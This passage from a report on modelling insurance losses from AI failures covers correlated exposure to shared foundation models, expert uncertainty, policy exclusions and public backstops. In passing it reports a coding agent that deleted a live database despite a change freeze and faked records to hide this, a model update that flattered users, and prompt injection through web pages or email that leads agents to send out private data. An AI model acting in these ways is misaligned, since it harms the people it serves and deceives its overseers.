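Less dramatic failures are worth replaying too. In 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o to be more agreeable, and withdrew the update a week later because it was flattering users and reinforcing some people's delusions. Everyone using the model got the change at once. An insurer could estimate the losses from a similar update that introduced errors into tax advice and went unnoticed until the end of the tax year.

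### How wide are expert estimates?

Without a usable record, modelers have to ask experts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends describing each step from the source of danger to the harm and estimating its probability. It also recommends using experts whose judgment has been tested, reporting the uncertainty and allowing for steps that depend on one another. It objects to treating a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities as the risk, because the score is only one input.

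Errors build up quickly along such a chain. Suppose a scenario has four steps, and experts know each probability only to within a factor of three either way. If their errors are independent, the estimated frequency of the scenario is uncertain by a factor of about nine either way. With a central estimate of one in 100 years, the true frequency could be anywhere from one in 11 to one in 900. For a $10 billion event, the average annual loss would lie between $11 million and $900 million. If the experts err in the same direction at every step, the error could reach a factor of 81.

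These ranges are hypothetical, but the pandemic modelers RMS and Metabiota did differ more than thirtyfold on the chance of a pandemic as bad as 1918, even though four influenza pandemics had occurred in the previous century. Estimates for AI catastrophes, which have no such record, are unlikely to agree more closely.

Trout and colleagues are more hopeful because insurers rated the risk of nuclear accidents accurately by the 1970s with very little data, which they credit to the insurers' inspections and engineering staff. However, engineers could estimate the failure rates of a reactor's pumps and valves. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers produce an AI model by adjusting billions of values to fit data, not by assembling parts they designed and understand. The nuclear approach should therefore work better for a data centre outage than for an agent that breaks into another company's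 computers on its own initiative.

### When last year's rate is out of date

Verisk attributes only about 1% a year of the growth in average catastrophe losses to climate change. AI changes much faster. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, task length would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. An insurer that fitted a rate to last year's incidents would measure weaker systems than the ones its customers will use.

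The risk can change even if nothing malfunctions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic restricted access so that defenders could repair their software first. Better models also help defenders, and developers replace much of the technology every few months, which removes old flaws. It is therefore hard to say whether the rate of successful attacks will rise or fall.

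CyberCube's model allows for sudden changes in cyber risk. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) gives the chance that the loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims, will exceed the insurer's plan by a given amount:

| Rise in loss ratio | Chance |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 25% |
| 20 points | 10% |
| 30 points | Low single digits |

The precedent is 2019, when the practice of renting out ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) spread rapidly among criminals. The average US loss ratio rose by 30 percentage points, and insurers as a group recognised this only when they saw the year's accounts in early 2020. If the annual chance of such a rise were 3%, it would happen about once in 33 years. That it has already happened once in the short history of cyber insurance is weak evidence that the chance is higher.

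CyberCube also has a "High" frequency mode, which simulates a period when attacks are easier to launch or attackers are less cautious. A modeler could treat AI events the same way. Suppose a $10 billion attack has a rate of 0.002 in an ordinary year and 0.02 in a year when attackers' abilities jump. If the chance of a jump is 10%, the average rate is 0.0038. If the chance is 20% and the rates for each kind of year stay the same, the average is 0.0056. That is above 0.005, so this attack alone would make the 1-in-200 loss at least $10 billion.

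This method divides the uncertainty among two rates and a probability, all of which the modeler has to estimate. CyberCube's percentages are for cyber insurance, so they don't cover court rulings, bad advice or physical accidents.

### An AI scenario for terrorism insurers

Trout and colleagues suggest that the Federal Insurance Office, the part of the US Treasury that runs the terrorism data call, choose a scenario involving AI-enabled terrorism. Insurers would then have to work out which of their policies would pay out. This would need no new law and would be a small change from the 2026 scenario, which already combined physical and cyber attacks on data centres.

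The exercise would cover only some AI losses. The federal programme pays only for certified terrorism, so it would normally not cover a faulty update or an AI agent acting on its own. The data call has also left out liability claims, which could make up a much larger share of losses from AI than from a bomb.

Trout and colleagues also want Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority and Lloyd's to commission AI scenarios, which could include accidents, with estimates of 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year losses for each. Insurers could estimate the cost of a specified failure now, but they can't tell whether it is a 1-in-250-year loss without a rate for that failure and for every other one that could cost as much.

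## An AI catastrophe model: exposure, vulnerability and policy terms

An insurer can estimate what an AI failure would cost it even if nobody knows how often such failures happen. Suppose an insurer has 2,000 business policies, each for a different client, and 40% of those clients depend on one foundation model. If a flaw in that model leads 5% of the 800 dependent clients to file a claim, and the average claim is $1.5 million, the insurer would receive 40 claims and owe $60 million.

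If the flaw has a 2% chance of occurring each year, the expected cost is $1.2 million a year, or $600 per policy. An insurer that treated AI claims as independent, like house fires, would expect an average of 0.8 claims a year, for the same $1.2 million. By the Poisson formula, its 1-in-200-year loss would be four claims, or $6 million, whereas with a shared flaw it is the full $60 million.

| Clients that depend on the model | Loss if the flaw occurs | Expected annual cost at a 0.5% rate | At 2% | At 5% |
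|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $30m | $0.15m | $0.6m | $1.5m |
| 40% | $60m | $0.3m | $1.2m | $3.0m |
| 80% | $120m | $0.6m | $2.4m | $6.0m |

The loss in the second column is also the 1-in-200 loss at every rate in the table, so the insurer could decide how much capital to hold against this flaw without knowing whether to expect it once in 20 years or once in 100. It does need the rate to set a price, because the expected cost at the highest rate is ten times the cost at the lowest. If the annual rate were below 0.5%, the flaw would drop out of the 1-in-200 loss, as the truck bomb did in the terrorism example, but it would still cost $60 million if it occurred.

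### Which clients depend on which model

The 40% is the invented figure that an insurer has the best chance of replacing with real data. The figures available now describe the whole market. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have over 80% of the enterprise market for foundation models, and that three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the cloud services AI agents run on. An insurer that specialises in law firms might have far more or far fewer clients on one model than those shares suggest. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks the share of deployed agents that rely on the three model providers.

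Cyber insurers often scan clients' systems from the internet. A scan can show that a company uses Claude, Anthropic's model, but Laux and colleagues point out that it can't easily show what the company uses Claude for. A law firm that summarises internal documents with Claude and a brokerage whose agent trades on its own might look identical in the scan, even though the same flaw could cost the brokerage far more.

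The insurer also needs to know what the AI can do without human approval. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite being told to freeze all changes, and faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. An agent that could only suggest changes could not have deleted anything. Agents are especially dangerous when they can read private data, take in content from strangers and send messages out, a combination described in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email and have such an agent send him the data. Removing any one of the three permissions blocks this kind of theft, so it is worth asking whether a client's agents have all three.

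Some clients unknowingly depend on a model because they bought software built on it. Researchers found one weakness that affected every agent made with Agentforce, a Salesforce product. After the Thai floods, insurers also struggled to identify their clients' indirect suppliers.

Questionnaires can cover purpose and permissions, but the answers soon go out of date, and Laux and colleagues expect even well-intentioned answers to be wrong or incomplete. Underwriters may also be too optimistic. In surveys that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

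Model providers already have much of the missing information. They can see which version a customer runs, which tools its agents use, how often the agents make payments or run code, and whether the agents actually wait for a person's approval where it is required. Trout and colleagues propose that providers share such data with insurers, as some cloud companies already do for cyber insurance. This would require the client's consent and would leave out clients who use the model through another firm's software. Providers also have commercial reasons not to reveal who their customers are.

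Trout and colleagues want insurers to report their AI policies, premiums and loss ratios separately, as US insurers do for cyber. Those figures would show how large the market is but not how much of it depends on one model. A regulator could measure that dependence only by collecting each insurer's total policy limits by model provider and adding them up.

### From a flaw to a claim

The 5% in the example combines several steps, and an insurer could estimate each one separately:

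share of clients that claim = a × (1 − r) × (1 − b) × c

Here a is the share of dependent clients whose work the flaw affects, and r is the share of those that catch the errors through human review. Of the clients that miss the errors, a share b avoid serious loss by switching to a backup or installing a fix. Of those that do suffer serious loss, a share c have losses that are covered and exceed the deductible. With invented values of 50%, 60%, 50% and 50%, the flaw affects 400 of the 800 clients, 160 miss the errors, 80 suffer serious loss and 40 have claims. If review caught the errors at only 20% of affected clients, there would be 80 claims, and the loss would double to $120 million.

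Backup models mainly help when the main model stops working. Trout and colleagues say that most developers of AI applications keep a backup from a different provider ready, which would greatly reduce the cost of an outage. But a client has no reason to switch models if it doesn't know the answers it is getting are wrong. A backup also needs enough capacity to take over, and if a large provider failed, thousands of companies would switch to its rivals at once.

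Fast fixes limit how long a flaw can do damage, so a flaw is unlikely to build up hidden claims for decades, as asbestos did. But a fix doesn't undo harm already done, and it may not end the disruption. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Parametrix, a company that models and insures cloud outages, estimated that the failure cost the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that cyber insurance would cover only 10 to 20% of that.

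Insured losses are hard to estimate even when an outage is obvious. After Amazon's cloud service failed for most of a day in October 2025, CyberCube's early estimate of the insured loss ranged from $38 million to $581 million, although insurers knew which service had failed and for how long. Losses from a subtle flaw in a foundation model would be even harder to estimate, because clients might discover them months apart and not connect them.

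The sums in individual AI cases vary even more. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is seeking more than $110 million from Google, whose AI search summaries falsely said the state attorney general was suing the company. Cruise, a robotaxi company, paid $8 million to $12 million after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The report that Deloitte partly refunded cost about A$440,000. These cases made the news because they were unusual, and each involved one company, so they can't be used to estimate the average claim from a flaw that affects hundreds of companies.

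Insurers' own records would be better evidence, but Leung and colleagues found no published claims history for any of the AI policies they studied, and some of the main sellers had been writing them for less than two years. A companion study they describe compared AI cover with 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but none of the incidents involved it. This is weak evidence that drift is harmless, because a slow decline in accuracy seldom makes the news. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

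The best evidence that precautions lower claims comes from cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. They attribute the difference to insurers' choice of clients and the security measures insurers demand. It is unclear how much each contributed, since companies with poor security may have been unable to get a policy.

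Insurers that lack claims data can run tests, as engineers do for wind damage. In red teaming, testers attack a client's AI system to see how badly it can fail. In chaos testing, they introduce faults, such as corrupted output from one agent, and watch whether the other agents contain the problem. The results apply to the system the client runs today, while claims records reflect past systems. But the tests measure failures rather than financial losses, and a client can learn to pass them.

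Testers also need to check whether clients' defences fail together. Leung and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 95% for filters against known types of hidden-instruction attack. If criminals tried one attack on each of the 800 clients, and each filter had an independent 5% chance of missing it, about 40 attacks would succeed. But if all the clients used the same filter, a single new trick might work against all 800.

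An average claim rate of 5% can hide this danger. Suppose the flaw is mild four times in five, with 1% of the 800 clients claiming, and severe one time in five, with 21% claiming. The average is still 5%, and the expected cost is unchanged at $1.2 million a year.

| | Always 5% | Usually 1%, sometimes 21% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when the flaw occurs | $60m | $12m or $252m |
| Expected annual cost | $1.2m | $1.2m |
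| 1-in-200 loss | $60m | $12m |
| Average of the worst 0.5% of years | $60m | $204m |

The severe version occurs only once in 250 years, so the 1-in-200 loss does not include it. An insurer that looked only at that figure would think its risk had fallen by 80%.

### What the policies would pay

Most insurance for AI losses today is silent, meaning the policy neither names AI nor excludes it. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. The term comes from cyber risk. After the NotPetya malware attack of 2017 showed that cyber losses could fall under policies written without them in mind, Lloyd's required insurers to say in their property contracts whether they covered such losses.

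Insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, which cover businesses that injure people, damage property or harm others through their advertising. One form, CG 40 47, excludes both physical and advertising injuries, while another, CG 40 48, excludes only advertising and personal injuries, such as defamation. Some insurers have gone further. W. R. Berkley, for example, proposed excluding claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG asked for permission to exclude AI but said it had no plans to do so yet.

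It is uncertain how much coverage these exclusions remove. AI Central reads the standard definition of generative AI as broad enough to include automated decision tools as well as chatbots. Leung and colleagues sorted AI risks into 55 types and counted only three as clearly excluded by the standard forms, although they think a court could apply the wording much more widely. A modeler should therefore run the portfolio under both a narrow and a broad reading. The insurer also has to record which form each policy has and from what date, because an exclusion usually takes effect when the policy renews.

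Other insurers now sell policies that name AI risks. Leung and colleagues compared their 55 risks with 26 products, older types of insurance and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a public position, they covered the risk in 53% of cases, were silent on it in 27% and excluded it in 20%. The comparison relied largely on what insurers advertise, so 53% is an upper limit on the share of cases in which the contracts would pay. The largest coverage limit on offer is $50 million, from Trout's employer. Trout and colleagues say the biggest corporate users will need 10 to 100 times as much.

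None of these products covers the combined losses of many clients from one upstream failure. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude such failures for now, but the exclusion would be hard to enforce. If an AI gave a customer bad financial advice, for example, the insurer would have to show that the foundation model was at fault rather than the client's instructions or data. An investigator could put the same question to the foundation model alone, provided the client had kept a record of the question.

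Suppose the insurer adds this exclusion to all 2,000 policies, and its lawyers think there is a 70% chance that the courts will uphold it. The insurer's expected cost falls from $1.2 million to $0.36 million a year. But one ruling would probably settle all 40 claims, so the insurer would owe either nothing or $60 million. The chance that the flaw occurs and the exclusion fails is 0.6% a year, which is more than 1 in 200, so the 1-in-200 loss is still $60 million. British insurers faced a similar all-or-nothing ruling over pandemic closures.

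The policy's wording also determines whether many small losses count as one claim. Suppose a client's chatbot gives 300 customers the same wrong answer and each loses $20,000. With a $50,000 deductible per claim, the insurer pays nothing if the claims are separate, but up to $5.95 million if the policy treats them as one. Courts often look at whether losses happened close together in time and place, which makes little sense for a chatbot. After the 2001 attacks on the two World Trade Center towers, billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks counted as one event or two.

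One failure can also bring claims under several kinds of policy. If scammers fake a video of a chief executive, a deepfake policy may pay for the response to the fraud, but whether the company gets its money back depends on a separate crime policy. Laux and colleagues suggest that insurers fill in a grid of their six event families against 11 lines of business, marking each cell covered, excluded or unclear. In the example, suppose the insurer had also sold the clients directors' and officers' insurance, which covers executives when shareholders sue. If ten of the 40 clients each claimed another $3 million under it, the total would rise from $60 million to $90 million. The cyber team, which Laux and colleagues say usually handles AI questions, might not know about the extra $30 million.

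### What the insured loss leaves out

Policy limits cap what the insurer pays. If every policy in the example had a $1 million limit, the insurer would owe at most $40 million for the 40 claims, and the clients or the people they had harmed would bear at least $20 million. If all 800 dependent clients claimed the maximum, the insurer would owe $800 million.

Insured losses can be far smaller than total harm. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at more than $10 trillion. By early 2022, non-life insurers and reinsurers had reported losses of less than half a percent of that.

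Liability insurance pays for a death only if a policyholder is legally responsible, and then only up to the policy limit. A catastrophe in which people lost control of an AI system might leave no one to sue, or no working courts. No insurer can cover human extinction, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge, though they argue that covering risks correlated with it might help to control them. An insurer's model can reasonably leave out losses the insurer would never pay, but someone deciding how much society should spend to prevent AI catastrophes has to count them, and would be badly misled by the $60 million.

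Insurers can also increase the harm from a disaster by withdrawing cover. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the 2001 attacks cost about $150 billion, including lost economic output. Lives and property account for only $56 billion of that. They attribute most of the rest to frightened consumers, and think insurers added to the losses by withdrawing terrorism cover, which halted construction projects whose loans required it. Many businesses could similarly stop using AI if insurers all excluded it from their policies at once after a disaster.

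Clients and developers will also respond to the estimate. Suppose the insurer charges more for dependence on the leading model, and half of the 800 clients move to a second one. A failure of either model would then cause a $30 million loss instead of $60 million. If each has a 2% failure rate and they fail independently, the expected loss stays at $1.2 million while the 1-in-200 loss halves. But clients might claim the discount by listing a backup they couldn't actually use, or the second model might run on the same cloud service as the first. The insurer would have to update its exposure data at least as often as it changed its prices.

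### Measured limits or a public backstop

Insurers disagree about whether they can cover this risk. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure in a widely used model that brought thousands of claims at once. Leung and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory, arguing that clients would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst shared loss.

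An insurer can partly address this by limiting its accumulation, as it would around a city landmark. If it is willing to lose $60 million to one model, and assumes that 5% of dependent clients would claim $1.5 million each, it can sell policies to 800 clients that depend on that model, then stop or buy reinsurance for any more. The limit works even if the rate is unknown. But the insurer must know which clients depend on the model, and if it set the limit using the 5% average, it could still lose $252 million in the severe case above.

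One insurer's limits also don't protect the reinsurers behind it. If a hundred insurers had the same portfolio as the one in the example, the flaw would cost them a total of $6 billion, which the private market could handle. If 80% of clients depended on the model and 20% of those claimed, the insurers would lose $48 billion, close to the $50 billion at which Trout and colleagues expect private cover to run out. The need for government help therefore depends heavily on two percentages that insurers have hardly begun to measure.

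For larger losses, Trout and colleagues point to the US system for nuclear accidents. Private insurers cover the first $500 million or so, the nuclear industry jointly covers about another $13 billion, and the government takes responsibility beyond that. They say the system has earned the government a modest profit. An equivalent for AI would make developers pay for one another's accidents, giving each a reason to watch the others. The government could also require safety measures in return for its guarantee.

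A government guarantee can make insurers and their clients less careful, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence of this in the terrorism programme. Leung and colleagues expect a public backstop to be the last of six possible arrangements to appear, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. They think simpler steps will come first, such as clients using a second provider and groups of similar companies insuring one another. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes that the US government help build an AI insurance market, arguing that insurance can speed adoption.
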